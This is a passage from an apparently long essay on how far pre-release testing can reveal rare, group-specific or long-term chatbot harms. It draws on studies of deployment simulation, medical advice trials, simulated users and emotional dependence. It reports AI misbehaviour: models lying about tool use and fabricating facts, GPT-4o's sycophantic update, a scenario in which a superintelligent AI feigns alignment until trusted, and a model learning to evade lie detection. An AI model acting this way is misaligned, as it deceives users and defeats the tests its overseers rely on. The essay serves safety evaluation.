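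Suppose a group makes up 1% of users, and the chatbot fails in 5% of conversations with them but never with anyone else. In a representative sample, one conversation in 2,000 fails on average. If 1,000 people each hold one conversation, the test has a 39% chance of catching the failure (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer makes sure that 100 of the 1,000 people come from the group, the chance is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

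Now suppose the failure happens once in a million uses and is equally likely for every user. The chance of seeing it in a thousand trials is about 0.1%, whoever the testers are.

Let the failure rate be *a* inside the group and *b* outside it, and let the test include *g* conversations with members and *h* with other people. The expected number of failures is *ag* + *bh*. Replacing *n* outsiders with members adds *n*(*a* − *b*) to it, so the change helps only if the group's failure rate is higher, and makes a large difference only if *n*(*a* − *b*) is close to one or higher. The table gives the chance of catching a failure in 1,000 conversations with different people.

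| Failure | Representative sample, about 10 from the group | 100 from the group | All 1,000 from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20, only in the group | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000, only in the group | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000, only in the group | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, in everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Including 100 group members makes the test ten times as likely to catch the two rarer group failures, but that chance starts so low that the test will probably still miss them.

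Including the 100 members only slightly lowers the chance of detecting other failures. If a different failure affected one in 1,000 conversations with people outside the group, replacing 90 outsiders with group members would lower the chance of catching it from 63% to 59%.

### Combinations of traits

So far we have assumed that the developer knows which group to recruit. If it doesn't, it has to cover many groups, and the number grows quickly when groups are defined by combinations of traits.

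A company needs 59 testers from a group to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that affects 5% of that group's conversations. Suppose the company with the Swahili problem wants the same chance for every combination of 40 countries, four age bands, two sexes, and having or not having a disability. It would need 37,760 testers to cover all 640 combinations. Adding another trait with three levels would triple the number of testers to 113,280.

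Covering each trait separately takes far fewer testers, because one tester counts towards a country, an age band, a sex and a disability status at once. With 59 people per country, or 2,360 in all, each age band could have 590. But the company could then miss a failure that depends on two traits together, like the high error rate that *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women.

A compromise is to cover every pair of traits. The largest pair, country and age band, has 160 combinations, so this takes 9,440 testers if the company balances the other two traits within each combination. Each of the 640 full combinations would then have about 15 people, which gives a 53% chance of catching a failure confined to that combination. This seems a sensible place to stop, though recruiting enough people for every group may be hard. Weidinger and colleagues struggled to fill some groups when they combined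 only race and gender.

The figures also depend on the failure being common within its group. If it occurred once in 1,000 conversations instead of once in 20, each combination would need about 3,000 people, and all 640 together would need 1.9 million. A company is unlikely to recruit that many testers, so it has to decide in advance which combinations are worth checking.

### The limits of testing aircraft software

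Engineers who certify aircraft faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could fail.

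In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a chance of failure of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for about ten billion hours between failures. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

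Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether engineers could find faults, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. As programmers removed faults from one program, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the airliner standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would have taken 340,000 years.

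Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause many failures tend to show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and each causes fewer failures. From the 40th failure to the 130th in one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

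They also derive a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After a time *t*₀ without failures, the probability of surviving a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half. So after a million clean test conversations, there is only an even chance that the next million will also be clean, and a popular chatbot can have that many in well under a day.

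Knowing more about the system can improve those odds, but usually not by much. If a company's last ten products all met their safety targets, the corresponding estimate of the chance that the next one will do so is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far below the confidence an airliner needs, and it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without failures. A developer that retrains a chatbot after testing has the same problem.

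A program's reliability varies between users because they give it different inputs, and engineers have no general way to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still stood by their main conclusion. They said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a fixed number, as was commonly believed. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the results could be trusted.

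A developer can now simulate ten million chatbot conversations, but an automated judge has to read them. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will add about ten real cases to the flagged conversations.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures discards information, because a test conversation that came close to failing is counted the same as one that had almost no chance of failing. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. They use it to predict failures in large deployments from small tests, even if those tests contain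 no failures.

The method starts by estimating the elicitation probability of each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence. Each probability *p* is then converted into a score, −log(−log *p*), and the ten highest scores are kept. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, suggests that these scores should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

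Suppose the line gives the riskiest request in 100 an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and because the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 should produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful answers, but extrapolating from its results would have given warning of a serious problem.

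Jones and colleagues tested this method on automatically written requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many more samples. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method was right in three-quarters of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

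The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking this would take millions or billions of requests. They also assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same population.

The variety of testers affects whether that last assumption holds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real messages marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. One explanation the paper gives is that a test set can lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. The line then describes only the kinds of input the test included. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on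 rare ones, no method of drawing the line will help.

A thousand English questions about medicines, for example, would produce no near misses on Swahili clock times, so even a perfect extrapolation from them would miss the danger. Adding a few hundred Swahili questions could reveal it if some of them mention the time. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst failures follow the forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But the training still has to include the rare kinds of input in some form.

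Other methods make rare failures more frequent and then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model that often gives harmful answers. They sample from that version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. This can measure tiny probabilities with relatively few samples, but only for requests somebody has already thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

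Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the requests instead. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth each time, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But a mathematical procedure picks the words in these prompts, and a Kenyan patient is unlikely to type anything like them. The probabilities are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

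### Replaying old conversations

A company that already has a chatbot also has a large supply of realistic messages. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation, which reuses them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

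1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use automated graders to count each known kind, and treat its frequency as a forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

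The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It used 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about using tools. According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in seven.

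For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than the simplest forecast, which reuses the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be. The team also improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the results, so this was not quite a pre-release test. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

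| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do a sum while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations during the period they studied. When they later simulated that release, their automated search found the behaviour, so the method would have caught it in time. However, their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the largest error for that release. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment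 and the real one, which better engineering could reduce. The detection is encouraging, but it is a single case, made in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, probably because three of the four samples had only about 200,000 conversations each. By the formula at the start of this section, behaviour with a rate of one in 200,000 would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and 37% of the time it would not appear at all.

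Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. When the team searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, it assumed that its software would detect any new type of misbehaviour occurring at least ten times. After allowing for up to ten new types, the team could rule out only types more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000, but only for a failure the graders already knew how to recognise.

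Simulations are likely to miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests.

### Whether past users represent new ones

Replaying conversations removes the need to guess what people will type, but only for people who are in the records. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts or from software that connects directly to the model. The replayed conversations therefore don't include one where someone uploads a photograph of a prescription, or one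 where a nurse uses an employer's account.

To see how much the age of the conversations mattered, the team replayed both GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's own through GPT-5.4. If the simulation of the environment had been perfect, using the older conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. That is reassuring for a new version of a product whose users stay much the same. Williams and colleagues caution that it isn't evidence that the forecasts would hold if the model's abilities changed suddenly. A sudden change in who uses the model would presumably be at least as hard to predict.

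They also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection made in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older models. Forecasts from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. So conversations that are a few years old and come from different people can still give a rough forecast of overall rates. But the errors were measured by type of misbehaviour, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were for speakers of a particular language or for older people.

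Failures are also harder to detect when they affect only a small group. If Swahili speakers account for 2% of conversations, a sample of 200,000 conversations includes 4,000 of theirs. A failure confined to them must occur in one in 4,000 of their conversations to appear once in the sample on average. For a group that accounts for 0.1% of conversations, the failure must occur in one in 200.

If the logs are large enough, the developer can replay more conversations from small groups. A company with ten million stored conversations, 2% of them in Swahili, could replay all 200,000 Swahili conversations without recruiting anybody. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

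The company that is about to enter forty countries can't do this because it has few past users in most of them, so it still needs to recruit people. It could ask 200 Swahili speakers to use the current chatbot for real errands, keep their messages with their permission, and replay them against every later version at little extra cost. If each person supplied 50 messages, every new version would be tested on 10,000. But those messages would come from only 200 people, and there is an 82% chance that a failure affecting one Swahili speaker in 1,000 would affect none of them.

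## Harms that appear only in real or prolonged use

People may use a system differently during a test than they will after its release, contrary to the part of premise 5 about users. A tester may describe an imaginary illness more clearly than a sick person would describe a real one, or may enjoy a chatbot for twenty minutes without learning what it is like to use it for a month.

### Medical advice

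A patient has to work out which facts to mention, whereas a medical exam question already contains the ones that matter. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether chatbots' medical knowledge reaches the people who consult them. The results first appeared in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, and *Nature Medicine* published them in 2026 under a different title.

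Researchers in an Oxford study recruited 1,298 people online to match the demographics of British adults. They and a group of doctors drew up ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Everyone then had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help.

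When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that people using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was better at identifying conditions, at 47.0% according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, and no worse at choosing a course of action.

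Participants sometimes left out details the models needed. One, whose scenario was gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted that. In other conversations the model mentioned the right answer but the participant didn't use it. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, almost twice as often as participants named one at the end. The wording of symptoms also affected the advice. Reuters describes two people with the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache was advised to lie down in a dark room.

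Testing on people clearly succeeded here, and a much smaller trial would have given the first warning. Suppose ten people try one scenario each, and each has a 34.5% chance of naming a relevant condition. There is a 99.6% chance that at least three of them will fail, while a model working alone has only about a 1% chance of failing at least three of ten scenarios. Finding out whether the chatbot is worse than a search engine takes more people. A developer would need about 240 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 34.5% and 47%.

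The trial is weaker evidence for using varied testers. Its senior author, Adam Mahdi, calls for "rigorous testing with diverse, real users", but the trial mainly compared results with and without human users and didn't compare a varied group with a uniform one. Almost anyone without medical training would have trouble knowing which symptoms to mention, so a uniform group, such as ten people from the developer's accounts department, would probably have had the same problem. The team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, which may show how much the problem varies.

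The participants were also acting from a script, as The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out. Real patients know where the pain is without reading it and have more reason to press for a good answer, but they may also be frightened, embarrassed or too ill to type much. The success rate among real patients could therefore be higher or lower.

Another objection is that the models are old, but a doctor on the team says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they tested three newer models on four cases written by doctors, which opened with vague, misspelt messages. In nine of the twelve conversations, the model gave self-care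 advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, the patient thought they had food poisoning, but later messages revealed that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the nine cases to none, although the models still didn't reliably ask for the decisive facts. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens among real patients, but they suggest that a developer can fix part of the problem by changing the chatbot, even if patients don't get better at describing their symptoms.

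### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so a developer might prefer to simulate the patients with software. Mahdi's team also tried this, VentureBeat reports, by telling a language model to act as a patient, put the scenario into everyday words, keep its messages short and use no medical knowledge. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 47% for the control group. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that people do better with the chatbot, but real people who used it did worse than the control group.

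In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same parts. The simulated customers gave complete information early, stayed polite and quietly adapted when the customer service agent made a mistake. Real people showed more frustration and uncertainty, and the agent succeeded less often with them. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Generally more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers.

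Tests with simulated users can also underestimate how well a system performs with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 18 shopping tasks. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. Because the errors run in both directions, a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a few points from the simulated score.

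Simulated users seem least reliable for some of the people a developer is most likely to have left out of testing. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Among adults under 35, the simulation also matched Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian participants less well than speakers of Standard American English. Each group had only about 40 people, and the differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

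In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) recommend simulation as standard practice for testing chatbots that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They ran more than 5,000 turns of conversation in several languages, with simulated patients modelled on the circumstances and habits of real ones. This is a sensible way to look for failures, because a simulated patient who hides a symptom can expose a chatbot that never asks about it, even if nobody knows how many real patients would hide it. Developers still need real people to estimate how often the failure will happen.

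### An update that users liked

Real users can mislead a developer too. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

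OpenAI ran the update on stored questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of ChatGPT's users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' unease because users seemed to like it.

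The trial users' approval was poor evidence because the same kind of approval had probably helped to cause the fault. In this stage of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company then judged the finished model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the trial. If people tend to reward agreement, they would do so in the trial as well as in the training data.

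A more varied group of users would not have solved this. If people in every group like being flattered at least a little, flattery raises average approval whatever the mix of users. A larger trial makes matters worse. Suppose 70% of people approve of the old version and 74% of the flattering one. With 100 people trying each version, the difference could easily be chance, and a cautious developer might look further. With 100,000 on each, the developer can be practically certain that people prefer the flattering version. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a trial on one in a thousand would include half a million people.

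Testing on diverse people could help if some group disliked flattery and the developer looked at that group's ratings separately. But even then, the ratings would measure whether people liked the responses, not whether the responses caused harm. Someone whom the chatbot has just encouraged to quit their job may well press thumbs-up and only regret quitting weeks later.

The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, rather than whether they enjoyed using it. They were hardly a diverse group, since OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written rules for how models should behave. OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it's easy to give them too much credit. A direct test for sycophancy would have been more useful. For instance, a developer can ask the same question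 with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes to match the opinion. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which will help only if the company asks them about more than whether they like the model.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI noticed the fault within days. Emotional dependence can take much longer to develop, and two randomised trials followed people for four weeks to look for it.

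In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and participants didn't choose which version they got.

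In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Users of the warm versions said they felt six points sadder, on average, when each week's conversations ended. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session, and a month later those who had talked to a warm version were no more interested in AI companions than the rest. A developer who tested for a single day would have preferred the warm versions and missed the attachment. The team also found that making the model warmer made it more sycophantic, so this problem may be hard to separate from the one OpenAI had with its update.

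It's less clear that the attachment did any harm. After four weeks, the warm and cold versions had no detectably different effect on emotional health, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people liked the chatbot less over time but grew sadder to leave it. This pattern was found in questionnaire answers and is much milder than what a doctor would call addiction. Using a warm version instead of a cold one led to one extra case for every 23 people.

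In the other trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, American adults were asked to use ChatGPT itself for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting scores. The differences were small. Someone whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.1 points higher for dependence on a five-point scale.

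The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but not to different amounts of use. So people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The study had no group without a chatbot, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it. If those who left were the most bored or the most distressed, the results from those who stayed could overstate or understate the harm.

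People use these products for much longer than either trial lasted, but developers update them so often that even a trial of a few weeks takes up much of the time between versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or one about every ten weeks. A four-week trial of each would have taken up about 40% of the time between updates. A year-long trial would have ended several versions too late to inform the decision to release the version it tested, though the company could still have used the results to design later ones.

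### People the trials left out

Neither trial included children. Kirk and colleagues accepted only British adults, and Fang and colleagues accepted only American adults fluent in English. Both excluded people who failed attention checks or missed too many tasks, and someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to fill in questionnaires on schedule for a month. Very heavy users were missing too. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest ChatGPT user averaged 28 minutes a day.

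Severe reactions could therefore occur among users without appearing in a trial. If a chatbot triggered a crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, a trial of 2,028 typical users would have only an 18% chance of including such a person. The chance would be lower if the people at risk tended not to enrol.

Reinforced delusions are a particular concern. A man might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him signals with their porch light. If the chatbot is sycophantic and takes the idea seriously, he comes back with more evidence, and each reply makes the next step seem more reasonable. A rater who sees only one of the replies may think it kind. A tester who doesn't believe in the signals can type the same words, but has no delusion for the replies to reinforce. Neither trial was designed to measure delusions. The nearest evidence is from the British trial, where four weeks with a warm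 version made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about five points out of 100, while a single session had no detectable effect. This shows that prolonged use can shift a belief, but it is little evidence about psychosis.

No ethics committee should let researchers enrol people who are prone to delusions and give half of them the sycophantic version. That is the obvious way to learn more, but it would expose people to a harm that the researchers expected. The Korean study of stereotypes found that asking even healthy adults to attack a chatbot can distress them. Precautions also change what a trial measures. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, weekly debriefings and advice about relationships with AI, none of which an ordinary user gets. These precautions were right, but they may have prevented some of the harm that the trial was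 meant to measure.

Leaving people out of a trial doesn't keep them away from the product. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions. These teenagers are already exposed, without the monitoring a trial would have provided. The FDA made a similar mistake when it excluded women from early drug trials to protect them, which left doctors to prescribe the drugs to women without good data.

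Researchers could avoid part of the problem by recruiting people who already use a companion chatbot heavily and randomly moving some of them to a colder version, which the researchers would expect to help. The British results are somewhat encouraging, because people grew to like the colder versions more over the month. But the switch also has risks. Of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Developers can also have psychiatrists write messages that a deluded or suicidal person might send, then check the chatbot's replies. This endangers no one, but it can't show how the replies would affect such a person.

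### Testing by stage of life

Williams and Scurrell want testing to cover people of every age. They argue that developers test for a typical adult, and that developers' red teams consist mostly of technical professionals who can't easily imagine how a child or a confused older person would interpret an answer. They divide life into six stages and list five traits that affect how a chatbot can harm someone: how well the person understands what the chatbot is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skills it replaces, how much damage they can do by acting on its errors, and how likely it is to displace other people. For example, a teenager may find it hard to stop using a chatbot, while a finance director may stop easily but lose millions by trusting one wrong answer.

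For each stage, they propose constant testing with simulated users, attacks designed by specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing, and monitoring of real use after release. Independent evaluators would run all three. A system's coverage would be the proportion of stages and risks that have a test, a baseline and an alarm threshold.

The proposal usefully makes gaps visible, but much of it is untested, as Williams and Scurrell largely acknowledge. Nobody has shown that the five traits are distinct or that evaluators can measure them reliably in people using AI. The idea that chatbots stunt skills people are still acquiring is extrapolated from research on adults. It's unknown whether the three kinds of testing would find different failures, or whether outside evaluators would find more than a developer's own staff. The incidents that inspired the framework are mostly severe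 cases from rich Western countries, and some are allegations in lawsuits.

Their claim that vulnerability peaks at both ends of life is weaker than they suggest. It rests partly on how many of the five traits are elevated at each stage, but they list four for people over 65 and only two for children under eight, fewer than for teenagers. Counting traits is also a poor way to measure risk, since one serious weakness can matter more than three slight ones. The trials offer little evidence on age. Older participants in the American trial were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent, while in Britain younger adults were more likely to have sought companionship from AI.

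I worry most about simulated users if developers would use them in place of real children or people with dementia. Language models already imitate some groups of healthy adults badly, and there is less reason to trust them to imitate a frightened eight-year-old. A reasonable first step would be to compare simulated teenagers with conversations that real teenagers and their parents have agreed to share. If the two differ as much as simulated and real patients did in the Oxford trial, test coverage could look complete even though the system fails most of the teenagers who use it.

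## Whether testing by people can rule out catastrophic failures

Premise 5 also requires the system to behave in a test as it will after release. A chatbot that misreads *saa mbili* will presumably misread it for both testers and patients. The premise is less likely to hold for catastrophic failures, because some of them require an opportunity that no responsible developer would give the system during a test.

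### Pinker's argument

Steven Pinker gives a reason to trust testing in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article he adapted from it. He is responding to stories in which a powerful AI is told to make paper clips and turns everything within reach into them, including people. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge "without testing how it works", and that an AI able to transmute elements would misunderstand a simple instruction. He expects engineers to develop AI as they develop other technology, in small steps, with tests before use and constant adjustment.

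A year later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker wrote that Western societies once tolerated shocking numbers of deaths from accidents at work, at home and on the roads. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to make technology safer, and death rates fell by more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker finds it absurd that societies so obsessed with safety would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

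Testing before release is a good answer to stories in which nobody checks the system before switching it on. It doesn't answer stories in which people test the system and it passes. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one such story, from the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as an example of the forecasts he rejects. In it, a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", that is, until its aims seem to match what its developers intend. It helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and later kills almost everyone. The scenario may be far-fetched, but its disaster doesn't depend on anyone skipping the tests.

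In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". He was still disputing them in late November on a podcast episode that Michael Shermer (2026) released as *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*.

In 2018 Pinker knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, but in November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The statement calls the attempt "reckless". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) dates the statement to 18 November.

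Signing it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how likely disaster is. Geoffrey Irving also signed it, and in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. But Pinker's signature is in tension with an argument that relies on developers being careful. He could reply that in his 2019 essay he trusted society's norms and institutions, not any one company, and that public criticism of a company is part of how those institutions work.

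### Four ways a passed test can mislead

Holden Karnofsky would like AI safety research to resemble car safety research. Engineers crash-test cars, drivers try new models away from heavy traffic, and if testing misses a fault, the company recalls the cars. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he gives four reasons a good test result may mean less for an advanced AI than for a car.

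Karnofsky calls one difficulty the *Lance Armstrong problem*, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators found he had run a sophisticated doping operation. Suppose a developer notices that a model sometimes lies, changes its training and then counts fewer lies. The count would fall whether the model had become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when a lie would be caught. Karnofsky thinks the last of these could still be useful if the developer can audit enough of the model's real work.

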